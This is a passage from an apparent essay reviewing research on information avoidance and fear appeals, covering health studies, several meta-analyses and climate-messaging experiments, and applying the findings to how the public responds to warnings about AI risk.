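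None of these correlations shows what causes avoidance, and 87% of the studies were observational, meaning researchers measured people's beliefs without changing them. Low self-efficacy might lead people to avoid information, but avoidance might also lower self-efficacy. A man who hasn't seen a doctor for fifteen years may lack confidence because he has had little practice at managing his health. A humiliating experience in a hospital could also cause both, by lowering his trust and confidence and keeping him away. Self-reports are another problem, because someone filling in a questionnaire on a bad day may report being overwhelmed, fatalistic and unwilling to hear more all at once. Only 3% of the studies had registered their plans in advance, which left researchers a lot of room to choose what to report.

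The pattern does not seem limited to medicine. Offer and colleagues describe their results as in line with a 2024 meta-analysis by Liu and Chen of why people avoid risk information in general, where emotional and cognitive factors also matter most. The result about overload is perhaps the most suggestive for AI risk. Someone who stops reading because there is too much material, much of it contradictory, looks the same from outside as someone who stops out of fear. A shorter message might help the overloaded reader, but a calming one would not.

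### Paying not to know

Experiments can get closer to the strict definition of avoidance by making ignorance the expensive choice.

*Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016) measured how many people would give up money to avoid a herpes test result. According to Claremont Graduate University (2014), the 194 participants were sexually active people aged 18 to 25 who had their blood drawn and learned about the two types of the virus. They could then give up $10 to avoid a test result. Neither type is curable, but most participants considered type 2, which is sexually transmitted, more serious. Golman and colleagues report that 5% paid to avoid the type 1 result and 16% paid to avoid the type 2 result. Everyone who paid to avoid the type 1 result also paid to avoid the type 2 result. About two-thirds of those who avoided the type 2 result were therefore willing to hear the type 1 result,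 so they didn't dislike tests in general.

The design removes most of the innocent explanations. The participants had already given blood, so learning the result took no extra trip, and the payment went to those who accepted it. But a woman who knows that she has type 2 herpes may feel that she has to tell her partners, and some of the 16% may have been avoiding that conversation. That would still be willful ignorance, but with a motive other than dread. The other 84% took the money and the result.

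In another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments, people could pay to learn early whether they had won a lottery, even though they could not act on the result. They paid more often when the prize was bigger. People will pay to look forward to something good, which again suggests that savouring may explain part of the investors' behaviour.

In an experiment that Golman and colleagues review, Eil and Rao gave people an IQ test or had strangers rate their attractiveness. Each participant received a few early results and could then choose to see the final result. Those whose early results were worse than expected were less likely to want to see it, and some paid not to. In a much older experiment, Brock and Balloun played speeches through static that listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one asserting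 it, and non-smokers did the opposite. The measure is clever because it captures degrees of inattention, including that of a smoker who lets the static run but could still honestly say he heard the speech.

Each of these experiments observes one decision. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) asked whether some people are generally more inclined to avoid information than others. Most of their 13 questions describe a chance to learn something useful and possibly unpleasant, such as an estimate of one's life expectancy or the performance of an investment one decided against. In their first study, 32% of the answers were that the person probably or definitely didn't want to know, with a range of 21% to 51% across questions.

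When 500 people answered the questions twice, four weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.64, so the tendency to avoid information is fairly stable. It varies by subject. For example, someone who would rather not know what others think of her looks may be happy to check her pension. Gender, income, education, age and politics did not predict the tendency. People who felt more capable in general wanted more information, with a correlation of 0.21.

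Ho and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted behavior. Two weeks before or after the questionnaire, they offered 1,430 people a link to real information: a retirement calculator, a page on the effects of climate change where they lived, or a count of false claims by the president. People who scored one point higher on the scale, which runs from 1 to 4, had about 83% higher odds of accepting. That is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 65% chance. But most people score within half a point of the average, so the difference between typical people is smaller.

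The study by Ho and colleagues is the closest in subject to AI risk, because climate change, like AI, is a danger that a reader cannot remove alone. It is weaker than the herpes experiment in one way, because online workers paid by the task might decline to follow a link out of haste or boredom. Participants' answers to questions about quite different situations predicted whether they followed the link, which makes haste or boredom a less likely explanation. However, people who are incurious about everything would also produce that result.

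The share of people who avoid information therefore depends a great deal on what one counts. It is 5% to 16% when avoiding the information means giving up $10, about 30% when researchers include people who merely say they would rather not know, and more than 90% for a test that predicts an incurable disease. Someone could pick from these figures to claim either that the public is in denial about AI or that hardly anybody is.

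### An attempt to reduce avoidance

If low self-efficacy causes avoidance, persuading people that they have some control should reduce avoidance. O'Brien, Foust and Taber (2024) tested a similar idea in *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance*, using prediabetes, a condition of raised blood sugar that usually has no symptoms and that people can often reverse through exercise and other changes.

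In the first study, students read a magazine-style article arguing either that people can change their health or that health is largely fixed. They then saw a sheet of alarming facts about prediabetes and could use an online calculator to learn their own risk. On a six-point scale of belief that health can change, students averaged 5.2 after the first article and 4.2 after the second, compared with 4.7 among students who read neither. But this difference in belief had no detectable effect on who used the calculator.

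This fairly small trial of 197 students had a null result. The odds of avoiding were 25% lower among those who read that health can change, but the 95% interval runs from 71% lower to 94% higher, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. The students were also young and at low risk, so they may not have felt threatened enough to avoid anything. The second article made them less sure that health can change but did not convince them that it is fixed.

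The second study measured the beliefs of 735 adults online without trying to change them, and 43% declined to learn their risk. Confidence in looking after one's health had a correlation of −0.10 with how much people said they wanted to avoid the result, and −0.01 with whether they avoided it. Both are much weaker than the −0.28 that Offer and colleagues found across studies. One possible reason is that people who call themselves capable also like to say they are willing to hear bad news, whatever they do when someone offers it. The belief that one's own behaviour controls one's health had slightly stronger correlations, at −0.14 and −0.09.

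O'Brien and colleagues also varied what participants would have to do after a bad result. Some learned that anyone at high risk should make an appointment with a doctor, while others learned only that they would receive information about what to do next. In the online study, the first group had about 42% higher odds of avoidance, which corresponds to roughly 48% avoiding instead of 39%. The result is fragile, because it fell just short of significance when the researchers grouped people by what they had understood from the message, and it did not appear among the students in the first study.

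If the trial's result holds up, it complicates the advice to give people something to do. A recommended action can make bad news more bearable by offering a way out, but it can also be one more unpleasant consequence of the news. Someone who hears that taking AI risk seriously means changing careers may have a better reason not to listen than someone who hears that it means writing one letter. The trial doesn't test this directly, because it concerned belief about health in general, while response efficacy is a belief about a particular action. A better test would hold the bad news constant and vary whether people can take a specific, easy step that they expect to work.

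### When not knowing is reasonable

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, let scientists sequence his whole genome on condition that they withhold one gene, which is associated with Alzheimer's disease. He wanted to know nearly everything else. He presumably understood the value of information, and it is hard to identify a mistake in his choice.

Golman and colleagues argue that how people feel about their beliefs is a legitimate part of their welfare. Someone at risk of a genetic disease may live happily for decades before symptoms appear, and that happiness is part of their welfare. Not knowing can also improve performance. An anxious student may do worse in an exam after a practice test confirms her fears. Not knowing may help investors too. Sicherman and colleagues found that those who looked away in falling markets also traded less in them. Small investors tend to sell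 after a fall and miss the recovery, so looking away could save them money, at least over days and weeks. This is only a plausible guess, because the records show that people traded but not whether they bought or sold.

In Oster and colleagues' model of Huntington's testing, declining the test can be the best available decision for the person who declines it. Medical evidence gives this some support, since carriers who were unaware of their symptoms were less likely to report depression than those who noticed them. Klinowski and Paulsen answer that an early test would also help relatives, who have to plan care for someone who cannot see her own decline and may have to stop her driving.

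Offer and colleagues planned to combine studies of what happens to people who avoid medical information, including their wellbeing and how long they live, but there were too few studies to do so. Most of the research they reviewed nevertheless judged avoidance to be good or bad, usually bad. The disapproval may be right in many cases, such as when a cancer is treatable, but there isn't yet enough evidence to support it.

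Choosing not to know is easiest to defend when the information could not change any decision and the ignorance harms nobody else. A retired man who has heard the arguments about AI, has decided how to vote and now turns off the radio when the subject comes up may meet both conditions. Avoiding an HIV test is the standard example of failing the second, because a person who doesn't learn that he is infected can infect others. An engineer who helps decide whether a model is safe to release fails both, since the decision is partly hers and other people bear most of the risk.

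The harder case is the ordinary citizen who could do a little. Her attention makes almost no difference to what governments do about AI, so she loses almost nothing by looking away, and may sleep better. But everyone else is in the same position, and if they all look away, politicians have little reason to act. Golman and colleagues describe a similar problem with climate change, where people who avoid information that challenges their views can leave a legislature too divided to pass useful laws. In these cases each person's choice may be reasonable even though the result is bad for all of them, so telling them they are in denial misdescribes the problem.

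## Experiments on frightening health messages

A fear appeal, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, presents a threat to frighten people into a recommended action. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health, and have learned a good deal about how people respond to bad news they did not ask for. They still disagree about whether fear appeals work.

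### From fear to efficacy

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which American high-school students heard talks about tooth decay that differed in how frightening they were. The mildest talk changed the students' habits most. Janis and Feshbach thought that strong fear had provoked defensive reactions. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described people who stop thinking about the topic, people who become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments, and people who distance themselves from the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat.

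On this view, fear is an unpleasant state, like hunger, that people try to end in whatever way is easiest. A student who is slightly frightened by a message about dental hygiene will brush her teeth, but if it frightens her too much she will stop listening. More frightening messages should therefore be more persuasive up to a point, and less persuasive beyond it.

Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond separately to a danger and to their fear of it. A driver who learns that his brakes are wearing out can deal with the danger by booking a repair, or with the fear by turning up the radio so that he can't hear them.

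Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and extended in 1983, shifted attention from fear to the beliefs behind it. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* describes the theory's four elements. People judge a threat by its severity (how bad the danger is) and their susceptibility (how likely it is to strike them). They judge whether they can cope by response efficacy and self-efficacy. They protect themselves if they think that the threat is serious and that they can do something about it.

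Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992 combines Rogers's four beliefs with Leventhal's two responses to explain what happens to people who find a threat serious and cannot cope.

### Witte's model, step by step

Suppose a woman receives a leaflet about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

She begins by judging the threat. If she lives on the tenth floor, she will probably think the gas can't reach her, and the process ends there. She ignores the leaflet without needing to defend herself against it. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warnings on sweets that uses the model, calls this outcome "no response".

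If the reader of a radon leaflet lives on the ground floor in an area with a lot of radon, she feels afraid, and the fear makes her consider what she can do. She wonders whether a fan under the floor would remove the gas, and whether she could afford one and find a builder to fit it. If the leaflet doesn't cover these points, she relies on past experience and what she already believes.

If both answers are yes, she tries to reduce the danger by ordering a test kit and ringing the builder, which Witte calls danger control. If either answer is no, she cannot remove the danger, so she tries to remove the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control. She might bin the leaflet and change the subject when a neighbour mentions radon. She might decide that scientists exaggerate. Or she might get angry with the council for frightening her, which psychologists call reactance.

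In Witte's model, perceived threat determines how strongly a reader reacts, and perceived efficacy determines whether she tries to reduce the danger or her fear. This implies that a more frightening leaflet helps while she believes she can cope and does harm once the threat seems greater than her ability to deal with it. Efficacy was also decisive in the dread model in an earlier section, but that model concerned a person choosing whether to open a report, and Witte's concerns her response after reading it.

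Almost any failure to act seems to fit the model after the fact, because silence, anger and disbelief can all count as fear control. To test the model, researchers have to vary threat and efficacy separately. If people with low efficacy took the recommended action more often when the threat increased, that would be evidence against the model.

### What counts as backfire

A message backfires if it leaves people less inclined to take the recommended action than if they had received no message. People often use the word more loosely, and the difference matters when deciding whether to send a warning.

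Imagine three groups of 100 smokers. In the group that gets no leaflet, 20 try to quit, compared with 28 in the group that gets a calm leaflet and 23 in the group that gets a frightening one. The frightening leaflet worked less well than the calm one but better than no leaflet. It would have backfired only if fewer than 20 had tried to quit.

A study that compares only the two leaflets cannot detect backfire. If 12 smokers try to quit after the calm leaflet and 16 after the frightening one, the frightening leaflet looks like a success, even if both leaflets made smokers less likely to try.

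A defensive reaction to a health message does not mean that the message backfired. People who resent a message do tend to be less persuaded by it. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which pools earlier studies, reports a correlation with persuasion of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. But in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) describe a four-country study of cigarette warnings in which smokers who resented the labels more were slightly more likely to try to quit. Perhaps the smokers who felt that the warnings applied to them were the most annoyed.

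### What the averages show

Witte later tested her model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), which pooled the results of many studies and concluded that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones. Behaviour changed most when a strong appeal came with a message that raised efficacy. Strong appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, as the model predicts. People can respond defensively without doing less to protect their health, so this result does not show that the appeals backfired.

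*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined a larger collection of 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. It included experiments that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or none at all, and that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by how much individuals vary. If 20% of the comparison group went for a check-up, an effect of this size would mean that about 30% of the people who saw the frightening message went.

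The table shows how the effect varied with the message, the recommended action and the audience.

| Kind of study | d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stressed severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
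| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

With the same 20% baseline, about 27% of people would act after a frightening message without an efficacy statement, and about 35% after one with it. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong prediction, that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, from a weak one, that they only work less well. The figures support the weak prediction and contradict the strong one. The researchers also found no category of message, action or audience in which the average effect was reliably negative, and concluded that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

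That claim is about categories, and individual studies varied enormously. About 85% of the variation between them reflected real differences, not chance. If the true effects followed a bell curve with the spread these statistics imply, very roughly a quarter would fall below zero. Some of the comparisons were with milder messages, so a negative result does not always mean that the frightening message backfired. But an average effect of 0.29 is compatible with a fair number of messages doing harm, under conditions nobody has yet identified.

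The results also do not refute Witte's model, because people who receive a message without an efficacy statement may already feel able to act. Nearly everyone knows that toothbrushing works and how to do it. The model predicts that frightening messages can backfire when people believe that nothing will help, but few researchers are willing to induce that belief, since they would have to tell people that a protective action is useless or beyond them.

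Warnings about large dangers often say how terrible a catastrophe would be but not why it might happen to the person hearing them. Messages like these, which stress severity but not susceptibility, were weaker than messages that stressed both. For behaviour alone, the interval for the effect of severity-only messages was −0.08 to 0.42, so they may not have changed what people did. The interval for messages that stressed both was 0.24 to 0.63.

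### More fear for people who already know

Much of this research is on people who learn something from the message. People who already know about a danger may respond differently, and a few studies offer evidence about them.

Comparing frightening messages with mild ones doesn't show whether more fear is better, because laboratories may define "high" and "moderate" fear differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore used only the 21 samples in which researchers had tried at least three levels of fear. They found no clear difference between high and moderate fear (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24), and so no sign of the decline in effectiveness at higher fear that Janis and Feshbach had reported. The interval is wide enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction.

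The curve may still hold within each person. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite recent experiments that tracked changes in the same person's fear instead of comparing different people, and found that persuasion rose and then fell. Too few researchers have used this design for anyone to pool the results.

*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with about 370 people during the pandemic, when the public was already very well informed about the threat. Participants read either a more or a less threatening article, with more or less encouragement about what they could do. The more threatening article raised perceived threat only from 16.5 to 16.9, on a scale where individuals typically differed by about 3.5. It did not raise intentions to take precautions,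 which averaged 58.0 after the more threatening article and 58.1 after the milder one.

The most likely reason is that one more article could add little to what the participants already believed. The encouragement raised self-efficacy slightly but did not change response efficacy, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if people became more confident that the precautions worked. Still, repeating an alarming message to people who have already accepted it will probably have only a small effect.

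### Telling people that it works, or that they can do it

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any statement about efficacy, whether it said that the action works or that the reader can manage it. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of statement. They included 84 papers with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and looked only at intentions and behaviour.

Fear appeals that said the recommended action works (response efficacy) had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that they are able to take the action (self-efficacy) made no clear difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when the message included this information and 0.31 when it didn't. Messages with both kinds of information did not reliably outperform messages with neither, which is surprising because Rogers's and Witte's theories hold that people need both beliefs.

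A second analysis covered the 19 comparisons in which researchers had added efficacy information to a frightening message or removed it. Adding response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding both kinds of efficacy information raised them by 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigsby and Albarracín advise people who write fear appeals to always say that the action works.

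There is too little evidence to conclude that self-efficacy doesn't matter. Only one study in the collection, by Wurtele and Maddux in 1987, varied self-efficacy information on its own. It tried to persuade women to exercise, and Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of its threatening message under four conditions, each with 40 participants: 1.42 with no efficacy information, 0.75 with response efficacy, −0.11 with self-efficacy and 1.22 with both. No theory predicts that pattern, and with groups that small it could easily be due to chance.

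The message "you can do this" may not convince a person who has failed to give up smoking four times, whereas a fact about how well a vaccine works is new to many readers. Bigsby and Albarracín list an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that grouped attempts to make people take a risk seriously by whether they had actually changed beliefs. Those that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, and those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98, though each group had only seven or eight studies. Moussaoui and colleagues similarly found that people who felt more able to protect themselves had stronger intentions to change, although the practical advice in their course had not made people feel more able. So self-efficacy probably matters, but messages are bad at changing it.

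The same collection contains the closest thing to a test of Witte's dangerous case. In 17 comparisons, the frightening message stated or implied that the recommended action would not work, for instance that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. The average effect was 0.23. In ten comparisons, the message called the action difficult, and the average effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23. Both kinds of message had small effects, and the second may have had none, but neither backfired on average. Very few people took part, however, with only 575 in the ten comparisons.

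### Why reviewers of the same research disagree

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on fear appeals and concluded that it does not show positive effects. They argue that frightening messages work only in rare circumstances, and that health psychologists who promote them are misreading the evidence.

Their case depends largely on which studies they accept. They accept only experiments that randomly assign people to a threatening or a non-threatening message, test each message at high and low efficacy, and measure what people did. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had applied similar rules to the studies in earlier meta-analyses and some others, which left six. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

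| Meta-analysis | Studies it kept | What it measured | Effect of the frightening message (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies that varied threat and efficacy separately | Behaviour | 0.31 with high efficacy, none detected with low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples comparing more fear with less, or with no message | Attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.43 with efficacy statements, 0.21 without |
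| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 similar comparisons with enough detail to classify efficacy information | Intentions or behaviour | 0.35 with response efficacy information, 0.18 without |

The rules for including studies affect what a review measures as well as how many studies it covers. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with no message wherever they could, so their average includes the effect of everything in the message, such as the advice and the reminder that the problem exists. Suppose that 20 people in 100 act without a leaflet, 30 act after a calm leaflet that gives advice, and 32 act after a frightening leaflet with the same advice. The frightening leaflet leads 12 more people to act than no leaflet, and the fear accounts for two of them. A council choosing between the frightening leaflet and nothing needs to know the total effect. Kok and colleagues are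 asking about the effect of the fear alone, which a writer needs to know when deciding whether to add a frightening photograph.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. In the broader collection of studies, agreeing with "I don't like speeding" counts as a success, but a change in attitude usually brings a smaller change in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 studies, most published since 2020, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 studies measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people in rural northern Nigeria a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the review reports no difference in how many got vaccinated. Their title refers to a "backfire effect", but equal uptake in the two groups is not a backfire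 by the strict definition.

The gap between fear and behaviour is clearest in road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people and found a very large effect on fear, with a correlation of 0.64, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' larger collection, driving-safety messages had an effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the interval included zero, so there is little sign that the messages made people drive more safely.

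Peters and colleagues' strict inclusion rules left only six studies, probably too few to tell a small effect from none. Their finding that threat had no effect at low efficacy is therefore compatible with the effect of about 0.2 that the larger reviews report. At high efficacy, where theory predicts that threats work best, they found an effect of 0.31, close to the averages in the larger reviews. The two sides disagree mainly about people who don't believe they can act. Both accept that threats do little for these people unless something raises their efficacy, but they differ over whether "little" means a small benefit, no effect or occasional harm.

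Smokers are the test case because they want to quit but doubt that they can. Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* summarises Kok and colleagues' argument that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to act), which smokers lack. Brewer, Hall and Noar replied that picture warnings on cigarette packs increase quitting, and cited a randomised trial. If they are right, a threat can change behaviour even in people who doubt they can quit. But a photograph of a tumour causes disgust as well as fear, so the trial doesn't show that fear was responsible. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection measured how afraid people were.

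De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, argue that defensive thinking can make a fear appeal more persuasive, contrary to what both camps assume. A frightened person wants to hear that there is a way out, so she may judge the recommended action less critically than a calm person would. This would explain why defensiveness and action sometimes occur together, but the effect depends on the message offering an action that she can persuade herself to trust.

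### Reminders of death

Terror management theory gives a different reason to expect defensive reactions. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski propose that people cope with knowing they will die by maintaining their self-esteem and a worldview that gives their lives meaning. When something reminds them of death, they first push the thought away, for example by finding fault with the message. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they strengthen their self-esteem and their worldview.

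This theory makes some odd predictions about health. A warning that tanning can kill might make people tan more, if a tan makes them feel attractive. A warning that mentions death should work better after a delay, once people's immediate defences have faded.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing messages that used the word "death" with messages that did not. When the recommended action meant giving up something that supports self-esteem, messages that mentioned death had an effect of −0.11, compared with 0.48 for the others. For outcomes measured on the same day, the effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for the others. Messages that mentioned death had larger effects later, at 0.79 within two weeks and 0.35 after that.

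These differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, but Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the predictions as unsupported because the intervals overlapped. That criterion is strict, since two averages can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap slightly. A direct comparison of the same-day figures gives a difference of about 0.18, give or take 0.15. The evidence is still weak at best, because some of the averages come from only five or six samples, messages that mention death tend to concern different subjects from those that don't, and regressions that controlled for the other characteristics supported the predictions no better.

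The evidence from the theory's own experiments is weaker. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 of them in 2010 and found a moderately large average effect, but many were small and journals may have favoured positive results. Many Labs 4, a preregistered replication project, repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students who had written about their own death preferred an essay praising the United States over a critical one more strongly than other students did. The project tested about 1,550 people at 17 laboratories, some of which followed a procedure the original researchers had helped design. It found no effect with or without that procedure.

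Supporters of the theory replied that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that an effect appeared in laboratories that had large enough samples and advice from the original researchers. Other researchers then analysed the data under many rules for excluding people and laboratories, and still found evidence against an effect. One failed experiment doesn't refute a theory, and this one tested loyalty to a worldview, not whether people turn away from a warning. But the theory has too little support for us to assume that warnings about human extinction will make people defensive simply because they mention death.

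### Audiences who cannot leave

Nearly all these experiments have a major limitation for studying avoidance. Participants see the message because a researcher shows it to them, often after paying them or offering course credit. They can get bored or angry, but they can't easily turn the page as people do at home.

Suppose that 1,000 people receive a calm leaflet and another 1,000 receive a frightening one. In a laboratory, where everyone reads the leaflet, 25% act after the calm one and 35% after the frightening one. At home, 600 people read the calm leaflet but only 300 read the frightening one, and 10% of those who don't read it act anyway. The calm leaflet then leads 190 people to act (150 readers and 40 others) and the frightening one 175 (105 readers and 70 others). The frightening leaflet is more effective among people who read it, as the laboratory result showed, but the calm one leads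 more people to act at home because more people read it.

Ordinary research practice can remove avoiders from a study, as in an experiment by Moussaoui and colleagues. They randomly assigned people in Mexico and Chile to one of three versions of a Red Cross online course about preventable diseases. One version contained only the threat, and the other two added practical advice, one before the threat and one after it. Of the 299 people who answered every question, the researchers excluded 45 who had spent less than five seconds on pages with text or videos. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it would also remove someone who clicks past a video about lung cancer because she can't bear it. The researchers measured denial, suppression (trying not to think about the threat) and explaining the threat away, but not avoidance, because it is hard to measure in an online survey.

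The study found no significant differences between the versions, which could mean that the advice made no difference or that the final sample of 230 was too small to show one. It also had no group without a course, so it could not have shown whether the courses backfired. People who felt more able to protect themselves denied the information slightly more, the opposite of what Witte's model predicts.

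Tannenbaum and colleagues found that effects were at least as large in studies outside the laboratory (0.31) as in those inside it (0.25). This is some reassurance, but field studies include school lessons, which pupils can't walk out of. In about four in five samples, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, too early to tell whether they had stopped thinking about it by the following month.

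Fear could also attract attention. The review of vaccination messages found that fear appeals generally made people more likely to search for information and more willing to talk about it. To find out whether fear more often attracts attention or causes avoidance, researchers would have to let people close a message whenever they like, record when they do, and count everyone who received it, including those who closed it at once. The experiment described earlier, in which smokers could press a button to clear static from a speech about cancer, came closer to this than most modern fear-appeal research. Warnings on cigarette packs are closer still to ordinary life, but they are unusually hard to avoid because smokers see them every time they want a cigarette, far more often than most people see news articles about a distant danger.

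Most of the research also concerns dangers that readers can reduce themselves. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were about health. Messages about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, and those about vaccines, other diseases and weight had 0.52. For the 11 comparisons about the environment, with 2,228 people, the effect was 0.06. Response efficacy may explain the difference, since a woman who fits a radon fan removes most of her own risk, but giving up her car barely affects the climate. However, the studies on the environment may differ from those on health in other ways, such as what they asked people to do.

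## Experiments on dangers no one person can remove

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer whether or not anyone else quits, but with climate change and nuclear war, each person's risk depends on what millions of other people and a few governments do. Someone can believe a warning about these dangers, know what to do and be able to do it, and still doubt that their actions would make any difference.

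### What one letter is worth

Suppose that an illness caused by smoking would reduce a woman's wellbeing by 100 units, and that quitting lowers her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. Quitting is worth 20 units to her. Suppose that a climate disaster would also reduce her wellbeing by 100 units, and that writing to her representative lowers its probability by one in ten million. Counting only her own wellbeing, the letter is worth 0.00001 units, which is less than the effort of sending it.

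The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Across a country of 300 million, the same tiny reduction is worth 3,000 units, and if she values a stranger's wellbeing at a hundredth of her own, the letter is worth 30 units to her. So she may have a good reason to write, but it is mainly a moral one, and it depends on an effect she will never see, whereas the smoker notices that she has stopped coughing.

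Unlike the smoker, the letter writer also has to believe that enough other people will write, that politicians will respond, and that the resulting policy will work. Her collective efficacy therefore depends partly on her political efficacy, the belief that citizens can influence what governments do.

Advice about personal action can even reduce commitment to collective action. In a 2025 experiment, *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, people who learned which personal changes cut emissions most became less committed to collective actions such as voting and protesting. The researchers gave them no figures for what collective action achieves, because nobody has good per-person estimates. They think such figures might have prevented or reversed the drop.

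### Frightening endings and hopeful ones

The best-known evidence that climate warnings backfire comes from two small American experiments. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly. A warning that innocent people will suffer terribly threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding the warning is false.

In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley students read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. The second experiment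 had 45 participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. They unscrambled sentences that nudged them towards or away from seeing the world as just, then watched a frightening climate video. Those nudged towards a just world were more sceptical afterwards.

These samples are very small for the claim. The first result compares two endings among people with strong and weak beliefs, which leaves perhaps two dozen students in each group. Neither experiment had a group that received no message. Feinberg and Willer later reran the test with two colleagues in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), which describes psychologists as still divided over whether combining dire messages with solutions raises or lowers belief.

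Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reached a related conclusion by a different method in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). They showed small numbers of British people images of climate change and asked how the images made them feel. Dramatic images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also made them feel helpless. Images connected to everyday life, such as saving energy at home, made them feel more able to act. The study recorded how people described their feelings while looking at pictures, which may differ from what they did later.

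### One warning in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a far larger test on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of eleven messages about climate change or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. Because the comparison group read nothing about the climate, the experiment could detect backfire in the strict sense.

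One of the eleven interventions was a deliberately gloomy text with pictures, in the style of much climate journalism. It told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes, and the text affected each differently.

- **Belief.** People rated how accurate they thought four statements were, such as that climate change is a serious threat to humanity. None of the eleven messages lowered average belief. The best one, which described recent disasters in the reader's own region, raised it by 2.3 points out of 100. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, split 51,224 of the participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country, and the gloomy message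 did not reliably raise belief in either half.
- **Policy support.** People rated nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. The gloomy message did not lower average support, but it did lower support among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate to begin with. It also lowered support among conservatives. The gap between its effects on liberals and conservatives was about 1.7 points out of 100, so this backfire was real but small.
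- **Sharing.** The researchers asked whether people would post a fact about eating less meat and dairy on social media. The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message, and did so even among sceptics.
- **Tree planting.** People could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished paid for a real tree, up to eight. The gloomy message reduced the number of trees among liberals and conservatives alike.

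This message ranked best of the eleven for shares but among the worst for trees. Sharing takes a few seconds and passes the problem to someone else, whereas earning trees meant the dull work of searching columns of numbers. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, which may be why even the best message barely raised it.

### Did the warning make people give up?

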